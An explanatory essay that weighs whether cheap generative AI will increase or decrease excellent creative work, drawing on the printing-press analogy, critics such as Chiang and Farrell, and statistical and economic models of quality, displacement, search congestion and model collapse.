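# Will generative AI raise or lower the share of excellent creative work? The printing-press argument and the evidence

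## The question and the printing-press argument

Generative AI is software that produces text, pictures, sound or video in response to a prompt, a request the user usually types in ordinary words. Developers build it by training a program on very large collections of existing work. A language model such as ChatGPT can turn a one-line idea into a short story and, with repeated prompting, into a book. Image generators such as DALL-E and Midjourney make pictures from descriptions, and Suno and Udio make songs. In every medium, the software does much of the making, which used to take the most hours, while the user writes prompts, chooses among the results and revises them.

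Supply has grown fast. Monthly e-book releases on Amazon roughly tripled between 2022 and late 2025, to about 300,000, according to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of Reimers and Waldfogel's *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026). The French music-streaming service Deezer says it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day (Wendel, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, 2026). On the busiest days of June 2026, such tracks made up more than half of new uploads, according to *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*, a Hungarian PCWPlus article on Deezer's figures.

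Many people now call the worst of this output "slop". O'Toole (2024), in *Word*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, documented that *Rolling Stone* used the phrase "AI-generated slop" in January 2024. On 6 May that year, a poet and technologist who posts as "deepfates" predicted that "slop" would become the word for unwanted AI content, as "spam" had for email. Two days later, the software developer Simon Willison adopted the word in a narrower sense. Willison (2024), in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, applies it to AI output that someone generates mindlessly and pushes on people who did not ask for it, but not to output that its maker has checked and stands behind. Merriam-Webster, the dictionary publisher, made "slop" its word of the year for 2025 and defined it by low quality and large quantity. Under either definition, counting slop does not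 show how many excellent works there are, because a dull but careful novel is neither slop nor excellent.

### Share, number and average

Whether AI will raise or lower quality depends on the meaning of "quality", which can refer to several quantities that may not rise or fall together. One is the average quality of everything released. Another is the number of excellent works, meaning works above a standard that stays the same from one period to the next. A third is the share of excellent works, which is that number divided by all works released in the period. Suppose a jury could score every novel out of 100, and "excellent" meant a score above 90. The figures below are invented.

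| What happens | Novels released | Number of excellent novels | Share of excellent novels | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new tool | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 40 |
| The tool adds 2,000 weaker novels, five of them excellent | 3,000 | 15 | 0.5% | 30 |
| The tool adds 2,000 weaker novels, none excellent | 3,000 | 10 | 0.33% | 30 |
| The tool adds no novels, improves weak ones and flattens some of the best | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 50 |

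A flood of new novels that adds five excellent ones and a smoothing tool that removes five would both leave the excellent share at 0.5%. Readers looking for excellent novels would prefer the flood, even though the average score would be higher with the smoothing tool.

Public debate rarely separates these quantities. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports a poll about AI music that Ipsos ran for Deezer with 9,000 people in eight countries. Of those polled, 54% expected more low-quality, generic-sounding music on streaming platforms, and 67% thought AI could cause a loss of creativity. Someone who expects much more generic music can also expect a few more great songs, so the answers do not settle which of the table's rows people had in mind.

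### The argument in steps

Jason Crawford, who writes the newsletter The Roots of Progress, makes perhaps the clearest optimistic case in an essay that treats slop as the by-product of a good trend. The following summary of his argument separates the share of excellent work from the number of excellent works.

1. People make a thing when they expect its value to exceed the cost of making it. A film that costs tens of millions of dollars needs someone with money to judge it worth funding.
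2. When making becomes cheap, many works that were not worth the cost become worth it, and their makers take less care over each one. Volume grows and the average, in Crawford's words, "necessarily falls".
3. Nobody can tell reliably beforehand which works will be excellent. Cheap making allows more attempts, including attempts that a gatekeeper (a publisher, label, editor or platform that decides what comes out) would have refused.
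4. A few of the extra attempts turn out excellent. They are a tiny part of what the cheap tools add, so the share of excellent works falls, an effect known here as share dilution. The number of excellent works rises.

In *The Economics of Book Slop*, an episode of the podcast Justified Posteriors about the Amazon study, two economists describe the same hypothesis as more "shots on goal", where each shot is poor but there are a great many.

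The word "necessarily" in step 2 is too strong. The step holds if the tool changes only the cost of making a work and the new works are worse than the earlier ones. If the tool also improves the weak works that people would have made anyway, the average could rise.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which Crawford supports with stories. Twelve publishers turned down *Harry Potter* before one accepted it. Crawford's own writing had about 50 subscribers for its first two and a half years and now has more than 50,000. These cases show that gatekeepers and audiences can miss good work at first. But *Harry Potter* did find a publisher under the old system, and neither case shows how much excellent work never surfaced at all, which the argument needs to establish.

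Step 4 holds only if the people who would have made excellent works without AI still make them. If cheap competition drives some of them out (displacement), the loss of their work could cancel the gains from the extra attempts.

### The analogy with print

People who use the printing-press analogy tell the history of print in the same order. The press made books cheap, printers produced a lot of rubbish, contemporaries complained, and the same presses also produced works that later generations prize. The story is older than generative AI. Clay Shirky, a writer on the internet's social effects, used it in 2010 to defend the web. He wrote in *Does Internet Make You Smarter* that average quality drops quickly whenever media become abundant, while new institutions for producing quality arise slowly. In his account, print gave readers erotic novels a hundred years before scientific journals, and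 Martin Luther, who owed much to the press, called the multitude of books "a great evil".

In *The Shock of Inclusion* (2010), Shirky argues that the press was necessary but not sufficient for the scientific revolution, a qualification that later users of the argument tend to drop. Alchemists and the first chemists of the 1600s had the same tools and access to earlier work. The chemists of the "Invisible College", a circle of English natural philosophers, made more progress because they published their methods and argued over one another's failures. On this view, cheap copies lead to excellent work only where people build habits and institutions to sort and use them, which may take generations.

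Deni Ellis Béchard, a novelist and technology journalist, extends the pattern across five centuries in Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle*. After Gutenberg, printers produced chapbooks and broadside ballads, which sold for pennies in Britain. Some were drivel, and others gave Shakespeare and Coleridge material. In the early 1700s, poor writers in London's Grub Street wrote pamphlets and sensational stories for anyone who would pay. Samuel Johnson, whose dictionary defined "grubstreet" as inferior work, earned his living there early in his career, and Defoe, Swift and Eliza Haywood wrote for the same market. By 1908, roughly 8,000 nickelodeons, or five-cent storefront cinemas, were showing films continuously. In the 1960s and 1970s, B-movie studios trained Francis Ford Coppola and Martin Scorsese.

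For Crawford, each extra attempt is another chance at an excellent work. For Béchard, the cheap trade also trains people: Johnson learned by writing and Coppola by directing, under pressure and for little money. Whether AI preserves that benefit depends on who does the work, since a person who prompts a program for a hundred stories gets little practice at writing sentences. The comparison with the printing press is also questionable, because the press cut the cost of copying a text but left writing as hard as before. And Béchard's evidence is a list of successes. It shows that rubbish and excellence can come from one source, which few people doubt, but not how many excellent works the period would have had otherwise. Béchard does concede that AI differs in one respect, since making a work now costs almost nothing, while the audience has to spend attention on it and wonder what is real.

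### Sturgeon's law

Defenders of cheap media often cite Sturgeon's law, the saying that ninety percent of everything is crud. Theodore Sturgeon, an American science-fiction writer, was answering critics who condemned the whole genre by its worst examples. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Sturgeon's Law* traces the saying to a lecture of 1951 or 1952 and to print in 1957. In 1958 Sturgeon added two corollaries: trash in science fiction is regrettable but no more unnatural than trash anywhere, and the best science fiction is as good as the best fiction in any field. He meant that a field should be judged by its best work. In 1960 the reviewer P. Schuyler Miller went further and estimated that one story in a hundred was "really good".

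Sturgeon's law, the joke that ninety percent of everything is crap, is a weaker guide to AI than it sounds because it doesn't address how the percentage changes when work becomes cheaper to make. If the percentage stayed fixed, tripling the releases would triple the number of excellent works, a much better result than the printing-press argument requires. Max Woolf, a machine-learning engineer who blogs as minimaxir, thought in October 2023 that far more than ninety percent of AI output was poor, even after people had picked out the best results. That is one practitioner's impression of early models. The printing-press argument already predicts a falling share of excellent work, and the number of excellent works can still rise if volume grows faster than the share shrinks.

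### The case against

In *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) disputes that the extra attempts include any excellent ones. He describes art as the result of many choices. A ten-thousand-word story takes something like ten thousand choices, and a hundred-word prompt contains about a hundred, so the program must make the rest. It can take an average of the choices other writers have made, which Chiang calls "the least interesting choices possible", or it can imitate one writer and produce something derivative.

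Chiang offers a counterexample himself. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2 to arrive at twenty for a gallery exhibition. He kept only about one image in 5,000 but still had twenty to show, which looks like the printing-press argument on a small scale. But Miller wrote detailed prompts, revised the results repeatedly and chose the final images himself. Chiang accepts that a person who works this way can be an artist, but he doubts that companies will build for such users, because they sell tools that promise a lot of output for little effort.

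In *A Mean Defense*, Peter Bauman (2025), editor in chief of the digital-art publication Le Random, disputes the word "average". Bauman explains that a model does not blend its training examples into a mean but learns patterns and samples from them, so its outputs vary and can surprise. He is right about the mechanism, but that does not settle the worry. If a model's outputs range widely, it will occasionally produce something excellent for a person with the patience and taste to find it, but if they cluster around the competent, it will not, however many it makes. Researchers would have to measure how wide the spread is and how far it reaches above the best human work. Chiang was also judging fiction by 2024's models and granted that programs might improve, but the point about who makes the choices does not depend on when the model was made.

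Chiang later added an objection to the first step, about cost. In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), an interview from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, Chiang said that a film-maker's budget limits what is possible, but writing has very little overhead because a novelist needs only a pencil and paper. If that is right, cheaper tools should release more suppressed talent in film than in fiction, which has always mainly required the writer's own time and effort. Crawford could answer that a lack of time holds people back just as a lack of money does, and that many people with a good story don't have the time to write it.

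In *Even if AI makes art, it may be bad for culture*, published on Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell argues that AI may reduce the variety that culture needs, whether or not it can make art. Farrell borrows from the musician Brian Eno the idea that a healthy culture, like an organism in a changing environment, needs a supply of slightly wrong attempts, because a few of them lead somewhere new. Farrell's example is a chess model that researchers trained on the games of moderately skilled players. It came to play better than they did because it dropped their individual blunders and settled on moves that most of them would recognise as good. This is a gain in chess, but in the arts the same process would raise the ordinary level and remove the odd mistakes from which new styles come. Farrell also suspects that people who lean on the models will skip the bad early work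 that would have taught them. The chess result is a single case, and Farrell applies it only "to the extent that the lesson travels". Still, the argument weakens the lottery picture, because thousands of nearly identical attempts offer little more chance of excellent work than one does.

Seth Godin, a writer on marketing, argued in *The smush* (Seth's Blog, July 2026) that new creative tools "make the best a little worse and the bad a lot better". Desktop publishing, for example, made garage-sale signs easier to read but never matched hand-spaced type. Godin expects demand for works of genius to hold up or grow. But he expects less pretty-good and very-good human work, and as a result "less genius slips in as well". Displacing this work would therefore reduce the number of excellent works after a delay. This conflicts directly with Béchard's history, in which Defoe and Scorsese found paid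 work in the cheap middle of the trade. Godin's essay is a few paragraphs long and gives no figures, but its claim could be tested by checking whether experienced creators release less work or stop.

A commenter on Crawford's essay *In defense of slop*, on the forum LessWrong, raised a different problem. The commenter had found a video channel that posted about ten AI-made *Simpsons* recaps a day. Nearly all failed, but an occasional hit with hundreds of thousands of views seemed to make the effort profitable. Posting at that volume draws attention away from better work and makes newcomers harder to find. An excellent film that nobody finds adds to the number of excellent works but benefits no viewers. Crawford accepts part of this and calls for better search and discovery tools.

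Four kinds of evidence bear on these disputes. The history of print can show whether the precedent is sound. Recorded music, films and books went digital before generative AI arrived, so economists can study what happened to the best work when releasing it became cheap but people still made it. In controlled experiments, researchers give an AI tool to some writers or artists and not to others, which isolates the tool's effect on the average and best pieces but can't show who later leaves the profession. Sales, ratings and streaming data from online markets reflect both the growth in new work and the loss of people from the profession, but they measure use rather than excellence. For instance, Reimers and Waldfogel found in Amazon data that average use per book fell while the number of modestly used books rose, which doesn't show that the number of excellent books rose.

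## Theory: when the average falls but excellent works multiply, and when they do not

Crawford's argument holds if cheap tools add more excellent works than they drive out. That depends on how many works creators release, how good those works are on average, and how much their quality varies. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) put these quantities into a small statistical model in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, the January version of their Amazon study. In the model, average quality can fall while excellent works multiply, but only under certain conditions.

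### Counting excellent works

Treat the quality of each new work as a random draw from a bell curve. The curve's mean, μ, is the average quality. Its spread, σ, is the standard deviation, and about two thirds of works lie within one σ of the mean. The random draw stands for the unpredictability in Crawford's argument, on which the economists Aguiar and Waldfogel also built their study of digital music. If creators release N works and b is a fixed bar, the expected number of excellent works is

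N × P(Z > (b − μ) / σ)

where Z is a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. The fraction (b − μ) / σ is the distance from the mean up to the bar, counted in spreads. More works raise the number of excellent ones in proportion. A lower mean or a smaller spread lengthens the distance to the bar, and works become scarce very quickly out there.

If a work counts as excellent when it matches the top 1% of old works, the bar is 2.33σ above their mean, and 1,000 old works include ten excellent ones. Suppose a tool then adds 2,000 works with the same spread and a mean one σ lower. The bar is 3.33σ above the new works' mean, so only about 0.044% of them, or 0.88 of a work, clear it. The number of excellent works rises from 10 to about 10.9, but the average quality of all 3,000 works falls by 0.67σ and the share that are excellent falls from 1% to 0.36%.

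So the printing-press argument is arithmetically sound, but the gain is small. Output has tripled, while the number of excellent works has risen by 9%. The gain also depends on how high the bar for excellence is.

| Bar | Works above it among the 1,000 old ones | Works above it among the 2,000 weaker new ones | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old top 10% | 100 | 22.5 | 23% |
| Old top 1% | 10 | 0.88 | 9% |
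| Old top 0.1% | 1 | 0.043 | 4% |

If quality follows a bell curve, a large number of new books that are weaker on average will therefore include many good ones, few excellent ones and almost no masterpieces. A reader who loves solid genre fiction and a reader waiting for the next *Middlemarch* could agree on what was added and still disagree about whether it helped.

Small changes in the assumptions affect the result more than the number of new works does. All the cases here start from the same 1,000 works and use the 1% bar.

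| Change | Average quality | Number of excellent works | Share of excellent works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 more works, as good as the old ones | unchanged | 20 | 1% |
| 2,000 more works, mean one σ lower | down 0.67σ | 10.9 | 0.36% |
| 2,000 more works, mean one σ lower, spread 1.5σ | down 0.67σ | 36.6 | 1.2% |
| Same output, every work half a σ worse | down 0.5σ | 2.4 | 0.24% |
| Output 4.2 times as large, every work half a σ worse | down 0.5σ | 10 | 0.24% |
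| Same output, mean 0.2σ higher, spread 0.8σ | up 0.2σ | 3.9 | 0.39% |

The half-σ slip covers the case in which established writers also start to hurry. Output then has to grow 4.2-fold to keep the number of excellent works constant, or about six-fold if the bar is the old top 0.1%. Amazon's tripling of e-book releases would not be enough. In the first flood, the old works kept their quality, so even a few more excellent works were a gain.

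The last case is the smoothing tool, which improves the average but cuts excellent works from ten to about four per thousand. To keep ten, it would have to raise the mean by 0.47σ, more than twice as much as it does. At the 0.1% bar the loss is proportionally larger, from one work per thousand to one in about 6,600.

Greater variation in quality can also support the optimistic view. Suppose the newcomers are mostly poor writers but include people with odd ideas and unusual lives, so the quality of their works varies 1.5 times as much as that of the old ones. The average falls as far as before, but the number of excellent works more than triples and their share rises. A study that measured only the average could not distinguish this case from the earlier one, in which the new works added less than one excellent work.

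### Ranks, percentiles and the value to buyers

Reimers and Waldfogel use the model to distinguish two measures. Percentile quality is the quality of the work that beats a given share of its vintage, such as 90%. Rank position is the quality of the work at a given rank, such as the 100th-best release. If output doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 with no change in the curve, the 90th-percentile work is as good as before, but it is now the 200th best instead of the 100th. The new 100th-best work is about 0.36 standard deviations better than the old one. If output stays the same and the mean falls, both measures fall. If output rises and the mean falls, every percentile falls, but the work at a given rank may get better or worse. Reimers and Waldfogel give an example with five times as many products and a lower mean, in which each percentile is worse and each rank position is better.

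Percentiles can mislead here. Adding 2,000 weaker works lowers the 99th percentile from 2.33σ to 1.93σ above the old mean, even though the ten original excellent works are unchanged. The percentile falls because it now marks the 30th-best work instead of the 10th.

Reimers and Waldfogel value a set of books using a standard model of choice in which consumer surplus, the amount buyers would have paid beyond what they did pay, grows with log(1 + Σe^δ). Here δ is the appeal of each book, and the sum runs over all books on sale. Because of the exponential, weak books add very little, and it takes about 148 books that are five units less appealing to add as much to the sum as one book. But every term is positive, so an extra book can never make buyers worse off in this model. The model leaves out the time readers may lose scrolling past books they don't want, such as generated cookbooks.

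### Similar works are fewer attempts

Similarity between works does not change the expected number of excellent works that the formula gives, but it makes it less likely that any excellent work appears in a given period. Suppose the 2,000 new works are 20 groups of 100 near-copies, because many people asked the same model for much the same thing. If the works were independent, the chance of getting at least one excellent work would be about 59%. With only 20 distinct attempts, it is under 1%. The long-run average is still 0.88 because, in the rare period when a group succeeds, all 100 near-copies are excellent. Readers gain little from the extra copies.

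Partial similarity also greatly lowers the expected quality of the best work. Suppose half the variance in quality comes from something all the works share, such as the strengths and tendencies of the model that wrote them, and half from luck specific to each work. The best of 1,000 such works lies on average 2.29σ above the mean, compared with 3.24σ if the works were independent. About 55 independent works would give the same result.

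Farrell's worry about variety comes down to this arithmetic. "More shots on goal" is a good description only if the works differ. People can exaggerate the worry, because human works also resemble one another, as thrillers do, and users who bring their own material to a model will get more varied results than users who type one line. Experimenters can measure how alike AI-assisted works are.

### A heavier upper tail

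Creative quality may not follow a bell curve. *Assessing Scientific Creativity* (Simonton, 2012) defines the creativity of an idea as the product of three numbers between 0 and 1: its originality, its usefulness and how surprising it is. An idea that scores 0.9 on each gets about 0.7 overall, and one that scores 0.5 on each gets about 0.1. Averaging the scores would give 0.9 and 0.5, and highly creative ideas would be common. Multiplying them makes such ideas rare and gives the distribution a long, thin upper tail. *Scientific Creativity* (Simonton, 2021) adds that most ideas then score near zero, because a low score on any one criterion makes the whole product low.

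Simonton was writing about science, but the multiplication can also be applied to AI tools. Suppose a story idea scores 0.2 on originality, 0.2 on surprise and 0.5 on usefulness, taken loosely to mean how well the story works. If a program raises usefulness to 0.9, the product rises by 80%, from 0.02 to 0.036, but the story is still dull because its originality and surprise are as low as before.

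The optimists' case is much stronger if the distribution of quality has a heavier tail. On a bell curve, the gain in excellent works shrinks as the bar rises, from 23% to 9% to 4%. Suppose instead that the number of works above any level is inversely proportional to the square of that level, so that doubling the bar leaves a quarter as many works above it. Then works that are half as good as the old ones have a quarter of their chance of clearing the bar, wherever it is. Adding two thousand of them to the original thousand gives 50% more masterpieces as well as 50% more good books.

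In *Success and luck in creative careers*, Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019) collected the careers of more than four million people in film, music, books and science. They measured a work's impact by its number of IMDb or Goodreads ratings, LastFM plays or, for scientific papers, citations. In every field, impact followed a log-normal distribution, a skewed distribution in which the logarithm follows a bell curve. The upper tail is longer than a bell curve's, but this does not raise the number of weaker new works that clear the bar. If the new works are one σ worse on the logarithmic scale, the expected number that clear it is still 0.88.

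Popularity is also a doubtful measure of quality. Simkin (2020), in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, quotes correlations between popularity and rated quality of only 0.022 for books and 0.15 for films from the careers study. Janosov and colleagues' September 2019 text, by contrast, describes average ratings as highly correlated with the popularity counts. If Simkin is right, the long tail may mostly reflect fame, which builds on itself, and the shape of the tail for quality is unknown.

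### The equal-odds rule

In psychology, the equal-odds rule, which Simonton set out in 1997, holds that the number of successful works a person produces is proportional to the total number they produce. Forthmann and Dumas (2022), in *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity*, write it as H = ρT + u, where T is a person's total output, H is the number of hits, ρ is the hit rate and u is the difference between the person's hits and the number expected from their output. Under this rule, people who produce more should have the same hit rate as people who produce less, but their number of hits should vary more from person to person.

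The best test compares each scientist's busier years with the quieter years next to them. *And, not or* (Michalska-Smith and Allesina, 2017) did this for nearly 200,000 papers by more than 1,600 members of the US National Academy of Sciences. In a busy year, the most-cited paper tended to have more citations and the least-cited paper fewer, while the average was the same. Shuffling each scientist's citation counts at random among their papers, which removes any real link between output and quality, gave almost the same pattern. The most-cited paper does better in a productive year because publishing more papers gives a scientist more chances at a highly cited one.

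In most comparisons, the real careers did slightly worse in busy years than the shuffled ones, so producing more did lower quality a little.

Other evidence is more mixed. Forthmann and Dumas reanalysed data on 50 eminent American neurosurgeons and found that the rule fitted better than a regression line free to depart from it. The correlation between papers written and papers cited at least once was 0.86. But some researchers publish many papers that nobody cites, others publish few papers but almost all good ones, and six of the neurosurgeons had clearly higher hit rates than nearly all the rest. The sample also leaves out people who wrote plenty without becoming eminent. Friis-Olivarius and Christensen (2019), in *Not Quite Equal Odds*, asked 154 Danish business students to think of unusual uses for a brick, a towel and three other objects. Students who had more ideas also had better ideas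 on average, except among those who scored low on openness to experience, a personality trait. Jung, Wertz and colleagues (2015), in *Quantity yields quality when it comes to creativity*, ran a similar test on 246 people and also scanned their brains.

*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that the hit rate is fixed. It defines a hit as a paper in the top 5% by citations for its year and subfield, and finds that researchers across very different disciplines have higher hit rates before they get tenure, a permanent post, than after it. Age, new duties or a taste for riskier projects may explain some of the decline, but people's odds of a hit can clearly change when their circumstances do.

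The rule is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because it describes people who write more with the same skill and roughly the same care. A National Academy member publishes a few more papers in a busy year, not ten times as many. When a program writes most of the text, the effort behind each work changes, whereas the rule assumes it stays the same. Reimers and Waldfogel make the same point, writing that language models do not simply give the world more "draws from the urn". The rule also does not cover newcomers, and applying it to them would again assume, as Sturgeon's law does, that a fixed percentage of work is good.

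### How displacement cancels the gain

The examples so far keep all thousand original works. If some of those are lost, the small gain disappears quickly. In the first example, the new works added 0.88 of an excellent work. One in every hundred original works is excellent, so losing 88 of them, about 9%, cancels the gain. If "excellent" means as good as the old top 0.1%, losing a little over 4% is enough. Readers would then have two thousand new books to look through and no more excellent ones than before.

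The 9% figure is based on the assumption that authors leave at random. If only the weakest authors give up, few excellent works are lost, but if the best give up, far fewer departures cause the same loss. Janosov and colleagues' estimates show how much it can matter who leaves. They split each work's impact into a stable factor for its maker and a luck factor that changes from work to work. Luck accounts for 50.7% to 55.5% of the variation (on the logarithmic scale) in the fields they report, including 54.6% for book authors, and the rest depends on who made the work.

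If that split also applies to quality, and the threshold is again the top 1% of books, an average author reaches it about once in 1,200 books. An author whose stable factor is two standard deviations above average reaches it about once in 11, so it takes more than a hundred books by average authors to replace one by the gifted author. Janosov and colleagues also found that the biggest hit of a career falls at a random point in it, so an author who quits halfway gives up, on average, half the chances of producing that hit.

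So it matters who leaves, and economic models give different answers. *Market Design for AI* (2026) models an AI firm that buys training material from creators and has enough market power to underpay them. In the model, original creators cut their effort further below the level that would be best for society than run-of-the-mill creators do, even though original work is more useful for training and should give the firm a reason to treat its creators better. If the firm may take all work for free, no creator makes any effort. That strong conclusion depends on creators caring only about money, and many, including poets, do not.

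Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, model a platform with two human creators, one better than the other, and an AI trained on both. Without payment for training data, the platform has to let the weaker creator sell enough to stay, because her data leaves with her. With payment, her share of the AI revenue keeps her there even if she sells nothing. The platform then raises the price of human work, and all her customers switch to the AI, although it is equally good and equally cheap in both cases. Both creators earn more under payment, but consumers are worse off.

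Luo and colleagues use "displacement" to mean that a creator loses sales, not that she stops producing. In their model, displaced creators keep supplying work. The model also fixes the quality of each creator's work from the start, so it can't show whether displaced creators would still try to make good work.

### Search costs and congestion

Bad works can also do harm by making good ones harder to find, even if they drive no one out. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models a platform where audiences and works are spread over a range of tastes. In each niche, likes increase less than proportionally with the number of works, because people's time is limited. In the version where audience and works count equally, four times as many works in a niche bring only twice as many likes, so each work earns half as much (income dilution).

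In Chaimanowong's model, human creators make what suits their own taste, at a cost, while creators who use AI get a random draw from the AI's typical output at no cost. Because no AI's output exactly matches the mix audiences want, some niches are oversupplied and others undersupplied, and total likes fall below what the platform could have had. Chaimanowong assumes that AI users put no effort into steering the output and that works differ only in kind, never in quality, so the loss is one of variety. The model still bears indirectly on the number of excellent works, since creators in an oversupplied niche earn less and some may stop. Chaimanowong also cites a 2025 model by Yuan and colleagues in which mass adoption of AI by weak creators drives strong ones off the platform unless the platform charges for using AI.

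Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, published in January, go further and treat AI output as a kind of pollution. A buyer's benefit in their model is

θq − p − β ln(1 + ηD)

where q is the quality of the work, θ how much this buyer cares about quality, and p the price. D is the volume of AI-made work on the market, β is how much the clutter bothers people, and η is a scaling constant. The last term is the pollution penalty. Everyone who buys anything pays it, including someone who buys only human work. On the other side of the market, human creators face steeply rising costs as they aim higher. AI costs 5% as much as human labour but cannot exceed 65% of human quality.

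The least skilled creators leave the market, the middle group switches to AI, and the most skilled keep working by hand. AI produces work up to its quality ceiling so cheaply that nobody finds it worthwhile to make slightly better work by hand, which leaves a gap just above that ceiling. Zhang and Zhang call this gap the "middle-class hollow". Godin predicts something similar for different reasons.

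Whether people are better off depends on β. With Zhang and Zhang's baseline settings, total welfare rises from 0.264 to 0.952, mainly because the share of consumers who buy anything rises from 14.4% to 48.2%. Most of the new customers buy cheap AI work, while the share buying human work falls only from 14.4% to 12.8%. When β is low, more AI always raises welfare. When β is high, welfare rises at first and then falls as AI volume grows, and past a threshold in β, cheaper AI makes society worse off even though prices drop. Zhang and Zhang suggest a tax on AI volume, or a label that verifies human work and lets buyers avoid the clutter.

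They also simulated the transition with 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers. Human creators almost vanished between periods 40 and 60, and their number then settled at about 18% of the original group, or nine people.

Several of these results follow directly from the simulation's assumptions. Since AI cannot rise above 65% of human quality, no AI work can clear a bar set above that level, and the number of excellent works can only stay the same or fall. The 65% is a judgement about the models of late 2025, and the simulation also assumes that AI's creative skill improves about a fifth as fast as its technical skill. Zhang and Zhang say they tuned the settings so that some but not all human creators survive, and chose β to make welfare rise and then fall. The 18% therefore comes from a search for settings that give an interesting answer and is not a forecast. The simulation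 passed four of its six validation checks, according to a label on their plot.

Nobody has measured the pollution penalty, and it is unclear what form it takes. A reader who buys novels from one trusted publisher hardly notices how many others exist, but one who browses an online shop by keyword notices a great deal. In Reimers and Waldfogel's choice model, at the opposite extreme, an extra book never makes any reader worse off. The real effect presumably lies between these extremes and depends on how good search and recommendation are.

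### Buyers who cannot tell good from bad

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a market that collapses because buyers cannot judge quality. His example was used cars, where the bad ones are called "lemons". *Adverse Selection with Quality Variance* (2026) restates the mechanism. Buyers pay for average quality, so sellers of better goods refuse the price and leave. The average then falls, and buyers offer less.

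Suppose that the works on sale have values spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that each seller wants at least the work's value. Buyers cannot tell the works apart, so they offer the average, 50. Sellers whose works are worth more than 50 withdraw, which lowers the average and the offer to 25. Those with works worth more than 25 then withdraw, and this continues until only worthless works remain. The market avoids this collapse only if buyers value each work at least twice as much as its seller does, since the first offer is then at least 100 and nobody withdraws. *Adverse Selection with Quality Variance* derives this threshold for distributions in general.

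This mechanism does the most damage to the number of excellent works, because sellers of the best work leave the market first. But it fits creative work badly in some respects. A reader can sample a chapter, read reviews or buy from an author whose last book was good, and a novelist who has finished a book usually prefers a low price to none. The danger is greatest for newcomers without a reputation, the people the printing-press argument relies on.

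An "AI-made" label shows where a work came from but not how good it is, which limits labeling as a remedy. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) makes a related point about a market for AI systems. If sellers disclose only test accuracy, some bad systems with high scores still pass as good, and only full disclosure solves the problem.

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model a platform that requires creators to label AI work. Detection is imperfect (the best detectors are often less than 80% accurate), and audiences value labeled work less and punish creators caught hiding their use of AI. Mandatory labels benefit the platform only when AI work is fairly valuable but not dominant and the cost savings from AI are moderate. When AI is very good, the rule suppresses high-quality AI work, because honest creators lose audience for disclosing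 their use of AI. Labeling, a remedy for the lemons problem, can therefore itself reduce the number of excellent works.

### Models trained on their own output

AI developers train new models largely on text and pictures from the internet, which contains more and more AI output. Researchers fear this could cause model collapse, in which a model trained on the output of earlier models loses accuracy and variety, and rare, unusual examples disappear first. On the bell curve, collapse would lower the mean and shrink the spread, and a smaller spread reduces the number of excellent works first.

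*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, April 2026) examines how model collapse affects society as a whole. In the paper's model, people work in pairs on a joint product and share its benefit equally. Each person can do the work by hand, use AI or do nothing. A product made entirely by hand is worth b, and working by hand costs a person more than using AI. The value of AI work is b − mx, where x is the proportion of people who use AI and m is the strength of collapse. People copy whichever strategy gives the highest payoff.

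In the paper's own numerical example, the benefit b of human work is 4.5, and the effort is 2 for human work and 1.5 for AI work. Without AI, each person ends up with 2.5. When AI is introduced with strong collapse (m = 2), people switch to it until half of them use it, which lowers the benefit of AI work to 3.5. An AI user then saves 0.5 in effort but loses 0.5 as their half of the lost benefit, so nobody gains by switching. The user's partner also loses 0.5, which the user ignores, so average welfare settles at 2.25, a tenth lower than before AI.

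Baumann and colleagues prove that this always happens when people would have done the work even without AI and collapse is strong enough that some still do it by hand. They call such tasks "poetry". AI always helps with "busy-work", such as transcribing meetings, which people would skip without it. But people who get used to AI for busy-work may start using it for poetry too, which spreads the harm.

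The theorem depends on two assumptions. The first is that AI work is never better than human work, so AI can save effort but cannot add quality. The second is how AI performance responds to use, which the modellers set by choosing a number, m. With m = 0.4, their figure for weak collapse, everyone switches to AI and welfare rises to 2.6, compared with 3 if there is no collapse. Baumann and colleagues argue that experiments on collapse probably understate the danger, since early damage may be subtle and build up, but they do not estimate m for fiction, music or anything else.

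The model also leaves out how developers would respond to a decline in AI quality. They can filter their training data, keep collections from before 2022 or decline to release a new AI model that is worse than the old one. Any of these would set a minimum quality for AI work, but the formula b − mx has no minimum. And since welfare here is an average payoff, the theorem does not determine how many excellent poems people write. Half the population in the example still works by hand, and their work is as good as before.

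## What a study must measure to tell the outcomes apart

The average alone cannot answer the question, so a study has to measure several things. The table shows what researchers should find in four cases. Each row compares the releases of one period with those of an earlier period, when 1,000 works came out.

| Case | Average quality | Quality at a given percentile | 10th-best work | 300th-best work | Works above a fixed bar | Output of creators who do not use AI |
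|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More works of the same quality | unchanged | unchanged | better | better | rise in step with volume | unchanged |
| More works, weaker on average, existing creators unaffected | falls | falls | barely better | better | rise a little | unchanged |
| Same volume, lower quality | falls | falls | worse | worse | fall | unchanged |
| More works, weaker on average, and strong creators leave | falls | falls | worse | usually better | fall | falls |

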